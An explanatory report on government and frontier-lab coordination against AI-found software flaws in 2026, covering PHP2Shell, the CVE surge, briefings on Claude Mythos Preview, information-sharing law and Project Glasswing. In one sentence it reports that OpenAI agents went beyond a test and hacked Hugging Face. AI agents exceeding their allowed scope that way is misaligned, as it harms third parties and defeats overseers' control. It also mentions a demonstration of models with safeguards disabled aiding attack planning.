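# How governments and AI companies coordinate on cyber threats from frontier AI

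## What has AI changed about finding and fixing software flaws?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to get into a system, read its data or stop it working. An exploit is a working method of doing that, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. For decades, until 2026, a shortage of people skilled enough to find serious vulnerabilities limited how many were found. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can now search code for flaws cheaply. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a serious flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites, in about ten hours and for about $25 of computing.

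Attackers can use such models too, so governments and the frontier labs that build them have begun to work together through private briefings, early access to new models, programmes to repair critical software and, in the United States, a government clearinghouse for flaws. Each of these is meant to speed up or protect part of the process that takes a flaw from discovery to repair, which is much older than AI.

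### The life of a vulnerability

Someone who finds a vulnerability in an open-source program and wants it fixed normally tells the maintainer, the often unpaid person or group responsible for the program, before telling the public. The maintainer checks the report, writes a patch and agrees a publication date with the finder, and both keep quiet until then. This procedure is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of silence is called an embargo. Firms that redistribute the software or defend other people's networks often get the details early so that their protections are ready by the publication date. The process is not legally binding. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a defence of the practice by the large internet company Akamai, argues that it survives because participants accept that "they will sometimes know something they cannot yet say".

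Each publicly recorded flaw has a number under an international system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle, GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, issue the numbers, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates from 0 to 10 how much harm a flaw could do. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) notes that a high score does not mean that anyone will exploit the flaw.

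PHP2Shell shows how many places there are to get stuck. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and PHP2Shell is a pair of related flaws in it that became public in October 2026. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. The first flaw arises when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP can then leave half-prepared internal data behind and later treat it as valid (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

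A developer working on PHP under contract had noticed signs of this in 2024. Nobody then knew a concrete way to attack it, so more definite problems took priority. Each possible fix also risked breaking older programs, opening new ways to crash a site, or forcing outside developers to rewrite their extensions. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the affair, the maintainers wanted consensus but could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

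Two private reports restarted it. The security company Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a working attack that used the old memory problem. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. By mid-September, OpenAI and the security company Wiz had each reported another route of attack. AI tools helped in this research, though at Calif a person chose where to look. Since two teams had found the flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model could presumably have found it too, and the reason for leaving it alone in 2024 no longer held.

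Maintainers still have to check reported flaws, and AI has made that work harder. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who give no verdict on a report until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. From July 2026 PHP's developers published 15 CVEs and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Other projects have limited the time they spend on reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, closed its cash reward programme in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a minor or moderate flaw in curl must report it publicly straight away, and the team handles only serious flaws in private.

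Writing the PHP patch took about ten weeks from Calif's report, and the work was top priority throughout. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

The embargo then broke before 22 October, when the developers had planned to publish. On 20 October a user of the Hacker News forum posted the CVE numbers with a severity score of 10 instead of the correct 9.2, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. On the morning of 21 October another security company, Chainguard, released repaired copies of PHP about six hours before the official patch. A premature patch is dangerous because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was.

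A patch protects a system only once it is installed. The first reported attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after publication, a Symantec analyst told a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer supported, which made a fix harder to get. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for the host. Many teams that did patch could not confirm it, because the version numbers their servers reported were unreliable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services, parts of Wikipedia and the website of Australia's cyber agency, which carried the official advice, all went offline.

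Three weeks later the damage looked small. Akamai had estimated that between two million and more than five million machines were exposed, but ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found reports of millions of attempted attacks and only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the threat was overblown because the attack is harder to carry out on a live site than in a demonstration. Earlier intrusions may still be discovered. The PHP Foundation's director knew of no exploitation before the patch, while Amazon has reported an attempt four days before publication. Both can be right, since the attempt may have failed. But if Amazon read its records correctly, someone was already trying to exploit the flaw during the embargo.

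### The flood of 2026

PHP2Shell accounted for only two of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026. By mid-November, the bodies that issue CVE numbers had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of security responders, still expected about 66,000 for the year.

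VulnCheck's head of coordinated disclosure, Josh Bressers, attributes most of the surge to AI. Some of it comes from two large issuers of CVE numbers adding old flaws to the records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) noted, and some from the growing amount of software in the world. The count also misses some of the flaws AI finds, because cloud companies often repair flaws in their own systems without requesting a number.

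Mozilla fixed 271 bugs for a single version of its Firefox browser with the help of AI models it used through Project Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic. By one count, Microsoft's monthly patches covered 163 flaws in April, 621 in July, 972 in September and more than 1,400 in October. The October batch alone was larger than the total for any earlier full year, and it brought the total for 2026 past 4,000 with two months to go. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft credits large language models for the volume. Microsoft's own system uses more than a hundred specialised AI agents to find suspicious code and work out whether an attacker could actually exploit it.

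Attackers were already using just one of October's flaws when the patches came out, and that proportion is not unusual. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has held steady while the total has risen sharply. Google's threat researchers put the share at 0.23%, or one in 431, according to figures summarised in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The estimates differ mainly because VulnCheck counts every flaw it newly learns attackers have used, whatever the flaw's age, and divides by the number of new CVEs, while Google counts only flaws disclosed in 2026 that someone has already seen under attack. A steady share of a doubled total still means more attacks to deal with. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025.

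Researchers disagree about whether the flaws AI finds are more dangerous than others. Half of those that Google identified as AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers think this is largely because people point the tools at sensitive systems. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concluded that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm. VulnCheck sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it stands to gain if flaws are numerous and mostly harmless, and Garrity acknowledges that exploitation often comes to light months or years late. Still, his study measures the danger more directly than Google's, and it shows no sign yet that attackers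 exploit AI-discovered flaws more often than others.

### The gap between exploit and patch

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit software flaws range from one day to 80 days. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at one day in 2026, down from a week in 2025. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began in the first week. VulnCheck's median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, and has fallen further since the summer.

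Much of the difference between the figures comes from which flaws were counted. Rapid7 tracked 43 severe flaws, the kind attackers target first. VulnCheck counted all 495 flaws added to its catalogue in six months, including some that had been public for a long time before any known exploitation. The medians fell, but Garrity found no surge in attacks on newly published flaws. About 200 were exploited within a month of publication, similar to the previous two years.

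Patching takes defenders longer than almost any of these times. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a report by the ratings company Moody's, described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Compared with Rapid7's three days, that leaves a severe flaw open to attack for twelve weeks, while VulnCheck's 80 days gives a gap of one week. Both gaps are approximate because the studies cover different flaws, but twelve weeks is probably closer for the most dangerous ones.

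The delay is partly due to caution, because a patch can break other software and companies often test each one before installing it across a network. Microsoft's September batch caused problems that required an emergency repair, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. With batches this large, it makes sense to prioritise. Only 26 Microsoft flaws were added to the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities between January and mid-October 2026, and one analyst advised fixing those first. US policy has also moved towards prioritising. In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced its fixed patching deadlines with a system that ranks flaws by risk and allows as little as three days for the worst cases. In October, CISA gave federal agencies from Tuesday, when Microsoft released its patch, until Friday to fix the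 Windows flaw that attackers were using, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026).

How much AI is speeding up attackers is less certain. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation comes from flaws that were already public, and think attackers may be using language models to study patches and announcements and turn them into exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also reports that the company caught one group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believes AI helped develop the exploit. However, only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked describe AI as a working part of an attack. Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, says that discovery has exploded but that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized".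 The evidence so far suggests that AI has added the most work for the people who check reports, write patches and install them.

### Who knows what

Speeding up one step helps little if the next is stuck, and different parties hold the knowledge each step needs. Labs know what their unreleased models can do. This matters because maintainers put off repairs based on guesses about what attackers can do, as PHP's maintainers did in 2024, and those guesses may already be wrong because of what an unreleased model can do.

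Government agencies know which adversaries are active and what they are after. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a supermarket refrigeration controller, and its decoy machines recorded the first attempt to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database. Those attackers were opportunists, but it took the French state to blame a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for a separate campaign that sabotaged refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets. Investigators found controllers from the same XWEB family among the compromised equipment.

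Neither VulnCheck nor an intelligence agency can readily tell which shops have left an XWEB EVO open to the internet. The shops' operators know or can find out, as can operators of the power, water, banking and hospital systems that governments class as critical infrastructure. Operators also know what they can switch off without serious disruption. Maintainers have to write many of the fixes, because they understand why the code is the way it is and what a change will break. Without a willing maintainer, the process ends. The manufacturer of the XWEB EVO, for example, stopped issuing patches for it in March, so its owners have to hide it from the internet and plan to replace it.

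In the United States, four bodies do much of the coordination between these parties. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. He said in September that the government was working with industry to get AI models "deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and also protects classified and military systems, so it has reasons both to exploit software flaws and to fix them. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, sets patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies and keeps the public catalogue of exploited flaws, but it can only advise most private companies. The Treasury works with banks and other financial firms. Mondaq (2026) lists it, along with the Departments of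 Homeland Security and Defense, as a participant in Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI.

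## How do officials and companies brief each other on AI cyber threats?

A briefing is the simplest way for labs, agencies, operators and maintainers to share what they know. Someone who knows about a threat tells a chosen group, usually in private and often before the public hears about it. Four kinds of briefing are common.

| Briefing | Who attends | What they hear | Secrecy | What they can do afterwards |
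|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab briefs officials | Senior officials and security agencies | What a new model can do in attack and defence, sometimes before its release | Private, and classified if it touches on intelligence | Warn companies, or ask the lab to delay or limit the release |
| Officials brief companies | Executives whom the officials choose | The threat, and the precautions officials want | Closed-door | Check their own systems and press suppliers for fixes |
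| A lab briefs legislators | Committee members or their staff | What the model means for national security | Private, sometimes classified | Question agencies, hold hearings and draft laws, without repeating classified details |
| A sector body warns its members | Member companies, and sometimes anyone | Practical advice and signs of attack | Anything from members-only to public | Follow the advice, and usually pass it on |

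Classified information is the hardest to use. Only people with a security clearance are allowed to receive it, and passing it to anyone else can be a crime. A congressional committee can follow those rules, but a small water utility may have nobody with a clearance.

Most of what companies tell each other about threats is not classified. They usually mark it under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. Red means only the people in the meeting may have the information. Amber lets them tell colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, green lets them tell other organisations in their field, and clear lets them tell anyone. The labels have no legal force of their own, though a contract can require people to follow them. A red label can make a warning less useful, because an executive who hears about a flaw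 under it cannot ask the company's own engineers to look for the flaw.

### The briefings of spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old, and that it would not release the model widely. About 40 companies got access so that they could repair their software first.

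Before the release of Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior US officials and important companies on what the model could do, a source told Reuters in a report carried by RTÉ. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with officials. Representatives of leading technology companies also privately briefed the administration on what Mythos meant for security, according to a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, as relayed by Newsmax.

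About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and two large security companies. They asked how secure the AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report summarised in CNA's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call that included Elon Musk, and links it to Vance's growing concern after a White House briefing on Mythos. The accounts give different dates and participants, so there may have been two calls.

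These conversations went on while Anthropic and the government were fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, a federal appeals court declined to block the designation. Anthropic kept briefing officials anyway, which is a good sign for voluntary cooperation, but it also means that the government depended on Anthropic's goodwill for its knowledge of Mythos.

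The best-known briefing took place on the day of the announcement. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, met the chief executives of the largest American banks at the Treasury's headquarters. Bloomberg first reported the meeting two days later, citing unnamed sources. On 10 April a Treasury spokesperson confirmed that Bessent had convened it to discuss developments in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* reported that Powell took part, and the Fed declined to comment. Most of what outsiders know about the conversation comes from unnamed sources.

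Those people described a general warning. One told Reuters that the meeting was meant to make sure banks knew the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking steps to defend themselves. The heads of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo attended, and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon was invited but could not come. According to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*, the Fed regards all of these banks as important to the global financial system. Convenience may also have played a part, since most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings when the invitations went out.

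The bankers' options depended partly on whether they had access to Mythos. JPMorgan was a member of Glasswing from the start, and by May TheWrap listed five of the six banks among the companies with access. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Fed, which had warned the banks, had no access for at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions used that time to start patching.

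Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, gave the government some credit for the limited release, saying on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement attributed the decision to the model's abilities. Other central banks responded within days. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*.

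On Thursday 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. A News, citing Axios, describes them as among the first briefings lawmakers had received from the two companies on the cyber threats their new models pose. A committee aide said the sessions dealt with critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

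Little else about the sessions is public, but lawmakers spoke freely about a different briefing that week. It showed them how models with their safeguards disabled could help someone plan a shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and committee members said it had made regulation seem more urgent. Because legislators can describe such a demonstration to voters, it may well do more to change the law than a classified one.

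Private briefings can also leave legislators without facts they need to oversee agencies. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing, Representative Bill Foster pressed bank regulators for details of how the largest banks were using Mythos. The regulators declined to give any, according to Punchbowl News' *Vault*.

### What the 2015 information-sharing act protects

A company that shares what it knows about a flaw takes several legal risks. Customers might sue over what it reveals, and rivals who share information with each other might face an antitrust case accusing them of conspiring against competition. A regulator could use the information against the company, or a journalist could obtain it through a public-records request.

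The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. The act is often called "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. It lets a bank, for example, monitor its own systems for attacks. If the bank finds a flaw in payment software that its competitors also use, it can tell them without antitrust liability. If it also tells the government, it keeps its trade secret protection and its right to keep legal advice confidential, and the public cannot obtain the information under freedom of information laws. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that the act limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity. The act also overrides conflicting state laws.

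These protections cover what the act calls cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Indicators include security vulnerabilities, so a report of a specific flaw is covered whether a person or an AI model found it. A patch can count as a defensive measure. A lab's general account of what an unreleased model can do fits neither definition as clearly. Even for Gold Eagle, Mondaq advises companies unsure whether the act covers their participation to ask their lawyers about other protection, such as a contract.

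The antitrust exemption does not allow competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange plans for future competition. Two labs can warn each other about a flaw, but the act would probably not protect them if they agreed on when to release their next models. Separate briefings like those in April avoid this problem because neither lab hears the other's plans.

Supporters of the act cite the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the intruders and passed information to 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with strengthening that response. Companies did share useful information while the act was in force, but the case doesn't show how much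 they would have shared without it.

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that applied retroactively and extended the act to 30 September 2026.

A temporary funding law extended the act again, to 11 December 2026, the third short renewal in less than a year. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would keep the act in force until 2035. In July, however, the Senate failed to open debate on its own version because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has also held up a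 long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. At the start of December, the act was still due to expire on the 11th.

Industry groups say another lapse would do serious harm. In July, several of them told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). But the lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on how much companies shared, as Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) noted. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to fix the lapse, which it did. They would have less reason to do so if they thought the act had ended permanently.

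### The securities rules

Briefings can also raise problems under securities law, because news of a serious flaw can move a share price and anyone who hears it early could profit. The main US rule on selective disclosure is Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000. If a listed company gives important unpublished information to investors or market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, it must also make that information public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, or promptly if it was accidental.

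The rule permits many security warnings. It does not cover disclosures to government officials, so a listed company can brief the Treasury or CISA in private. It also makes an exception for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A listed software company that wants to warn a large bank about an unpatched flaw should get such an agreement first, because the bank probably employs brokers and fund managers, whom the rule covers. An embargo normally includes one. Many flaws are too minor to matter to investors, and the rule does not apply to those.

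Regulation FD binds companies that have issued securities, so it did not restrict what Bessent could tell the bankers in April. It also did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were privately held at the time. People who attend a briefing must still obey insider trading law, so they may not trade on information they have a duty to keep secret. The STOCK Act of 2012 makes clear that this applies to members of Congress, their staff and federal officials.

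### Where companies can advise the government

Officials can warn companies with few legal formalities, but asking a group of companies for joint advice is harder. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the federal government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and keep records, and few companies would discuss their weaknesses under those conditions.

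For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) allowed councils for 16 sectors, including energy, water and health care, to meet officials in private and at short notice under an exemption from the open-meetings law. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished it in March 2025. Some sectors then cut back their contact with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group until it could get legal protection again, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). These reactions are stronger evidence that legal protection matters than anything from the lapses of the 2015 information-sharing act, perhaps because CIPAC's members had no date by which to expect a replacement.

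The gap lasted 15 months and included all of the Mythos spring. Other channels stayed open, including the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and CISA's own partnership with security companies. A former CISA official argues in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that none of these channels gave each sector a standing forum for agreeing on advice.

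The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026. It has councils for individual sectors, regions, cross-sector threats, and industries that do not fit the usual sector boundaries. The cross-sector councils matter most for AI, since a flaw in one widely used program can affect hospitals, pipelines and banks on the same day. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

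The replacement council has the same exemption from transparency law that the old council had under CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2023), although CyberScoop's early report, *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, called the exemption a key difference between them. Despite the exemption, journalists and others can still request the councils' papers under the Freedom of Information Act.

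The larger change is that the director of CISA now has the final decision on who becomes a member and can also remove people. Under CIPAC, industries picked their own representatives. The change could make the councils faster and bring in companies that the old ones overlooked, since membership had sometimes stagnated and some sectors made it hard for newcomers to join. It also gives one official a great deal of control over membership. FDD, a Washington research institute that broadly welcomes the new body, wants CISA to publish its criteria and explain its choices, because companies are more likely to share sensitive information if they trust the selection.

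### Who gets left out

The main objection to these briefings is that they help the organisations that need it least. A large bank has hundreds of security staff and can phone Anthropic or the Treasury. A small utility or rural hospital may have one person looking after all its computers, who may learn of a threat from the news.

Officials invited six of the country's largest banks to meet with Bessent in person, while small banks had to work through their trade body, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA). The ICBA raised community banks' concerns with members of Glasswing, spoke to the Treasury and the White House, and set up an AI task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. This gave small banks a voice, but they had to ask for it after the large banks had already heard from Bessent.

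CISA's more recent talks with infrastructure companies are also selective, though the agency has explained how it chose the companies. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA picked about 100 for a first round in November. A government working group listed the companies whose services matter most to the economy, public health and safety, and national security. CISA compared that list with five or six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value, and started with the companies that appeared in both. Acting director Nick Andersen said the talks would extend to the firms these companies depend on, such as a port's electricity and telecommunications providers.

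This is a sensible way to identify where an attack would do the most national damage, but it will miss most small hospitals and water systems because none of them alone matters enough nationally. Attackers also choose targets that are not nationally important, such as the supermarket refrigerators sabotaged in France.

The usual argument for telling only a few organisations first is that each extra person who knows about an unpatched flaw might reveal it. PHP2Shell's embargo failed partly because companies that had good reason to know about it made mistakes. Mythos had a similar problem. Bloomberg reported in April that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside supplier, even though only about 40 companies were supposed to have access.

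Another argument for briefing major companies first is efficiency. When Microsoft repairs Windows, it protects every hospital that installs the update, including those that never heard of the flaw. A hospital that learned of the flaw before a patch existed could do little except disconnect the affected machines. And if a very large bank fails, its smaller competitors suffer too, so even they benefit when it is protected first.

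These are good reasons to restrict the technical details of an unpatched flaw to the people who can fix it, but much weaker reasons to restrict a general warning, which seems to be what the bankers received in April. Telling every bank in the country that new models could find flaws in its systems would have helped attackers very little, especially as Anthropic was announcing the same thing that day. The Treasury said at the time that it planned further meetings with regulators and institutions. Small banks could read about the first meeting within two days only because someone leaked it.

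General advice can be public from the start. On 25 November 2026 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group led by chief executives, published guidance for companies on preparing for the rise in AI-driven threats. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that the alliance had nearly 50 large companies as members and exchanges information with the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. These industry bodies collect news of threats and pass it to their members. For many smaller firms, they are the most realistic way to get an early warning.

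A warning is of limited use to an organisation without the staff to act on it. Small operators depend more than large ones on free help from the government, but CISA lost about a third of its workforce after Trump returned to office. It has since hired more than 200 people for essential roles and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). The House bill to renew the 2015 information-sharing act would require the government to be able to offer voluntary technical help to organisations that use the information it shares. The White House also has a pilot project for rural hospitals.

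Large banks may also need more than warnings. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a June letter to Bessent complaining that the administration had slashed the number of bank examiners and was curtailing supervisors' powers against unsafe cyber practices. If the complaint is right, officials told the banks to prepare for Mythos while weakening their own ability to check that the banks had done so.

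Foreign users have even less claim on American officials' attention. Software such as PHP and Windows is used worldwide, but early reports named only American companies as having access to Mythos. Canada and Britain could quickly arrange meetings with their own banks. Countries with fewer ties to the US government and the labs probably relied more on public announcements, although the response to Salt Typhoon shows that the United States can share information widely when it wants to.

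### Cairncross's case against regulation

All these briefings are voluntary for companies, and the Trump administration wanted to keep them that way. Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director until November 2026, argued for this at a Washington Post event on 1 October. According to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026), he said the United States had never faced adversaries with more advanced AI than its own. To stay ahead, he argued, the country had to keep innovating quickly while making its systems secure, which depended on working closely with industry.

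He objected to regulation because he thought it tends to grow. Once the government becomes directly involved in a technology, he said, it starts wanting to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse. Two days earlier he had rejected a "top-down regulatory regime" that would apply the same rules across industry, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. He also thought that AI was mostly exposing old weaknesses, such as outdated equipment, that organisations had neglected for decades, in which case rules for AI models would miss much of the problem.

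Lorrie King, deputy chief of staff in Cairncross's office, said in May that companies' insight often outpaces that of governments, and promised "open and proactive collaboration", MeriTalk reported.

The events of spring 2026 partly support Cairncross. Anthropic came forward without any law requiring it to, and the Treasury met with bank chiefs on the day Mythos became public. A formal regulatory process probably could not have moved faster. His other evidence was weaker. In July, OpenAI's AI agents went beyond a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which led to more calls for government action. Cairncross replied that engineering work on the problem had since increased "by an order of magnitude", but more work doesn't show that the systems are now safer.

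The bigger weakness in his case is that companies decide whether to give voluntary briefings. If a lab found something alarming and kept quiet, officials might not know to ask. Partly for this reason, some members of Congress and even some AI executives want binding rules. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have said that the administration is at times too deferential to technology companies and was slow to explain a series of autumn outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, which came from patches for flaws that AI had found. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports both complaints, along with Cairncross's removal. A person familiar with the decision said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Trump's choice to replace him is Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information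 officer.

Regulation can simply require companies to report certain facts, and the United States is about to do this for cyberattacks. Under a rule that will probably take effect in early 2027, companies in critical infrastructure sectors will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the rule exempts most small businesses. The rule covers only attacks that have already happened, so a lab that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would not have to report it.

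## What do frontier AI labs do to secure critical software?

After a warning, someone still has to search the software for flaws, check the findings and write the patches. Frontier labs have set up programmes to help with this work. They give access to their strongest models to organisations whose software many others depend on, search open-source code themselves, and pay for some of the repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the easiest of these programmes to judge, because the company publishes running counts of how many flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers and how many they have patched.

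### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that models with similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

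Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced.

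On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, health care or communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Most organisations that need better security were still outside the programme. In August, Anthropic began offering them results from the newer Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Customers of its paid scanner, Claude Security, could have the model search their code and suggest patches, but could not give it their own instructions. Other security companies are building Mythos into their products in the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that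 users who receive only a patch or an alert are much less likely to be able to steer the model towards an attack.

Glasswing no longer exists as a separate programme. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security workers less restricted versions of the company's other models. The merged programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

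| Tier | What members may do | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigate break-ins, analyse malware, confirm that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals; Anthropic aims to answer within two days |
| Red Team Access | Also develop exploits and attack systems they have permission to test | Organisations only, with up to 75 users each |
| Specialized Access | Also test critical systems such as power grids and flight software | A small group of organisations, with up to 25 users each |

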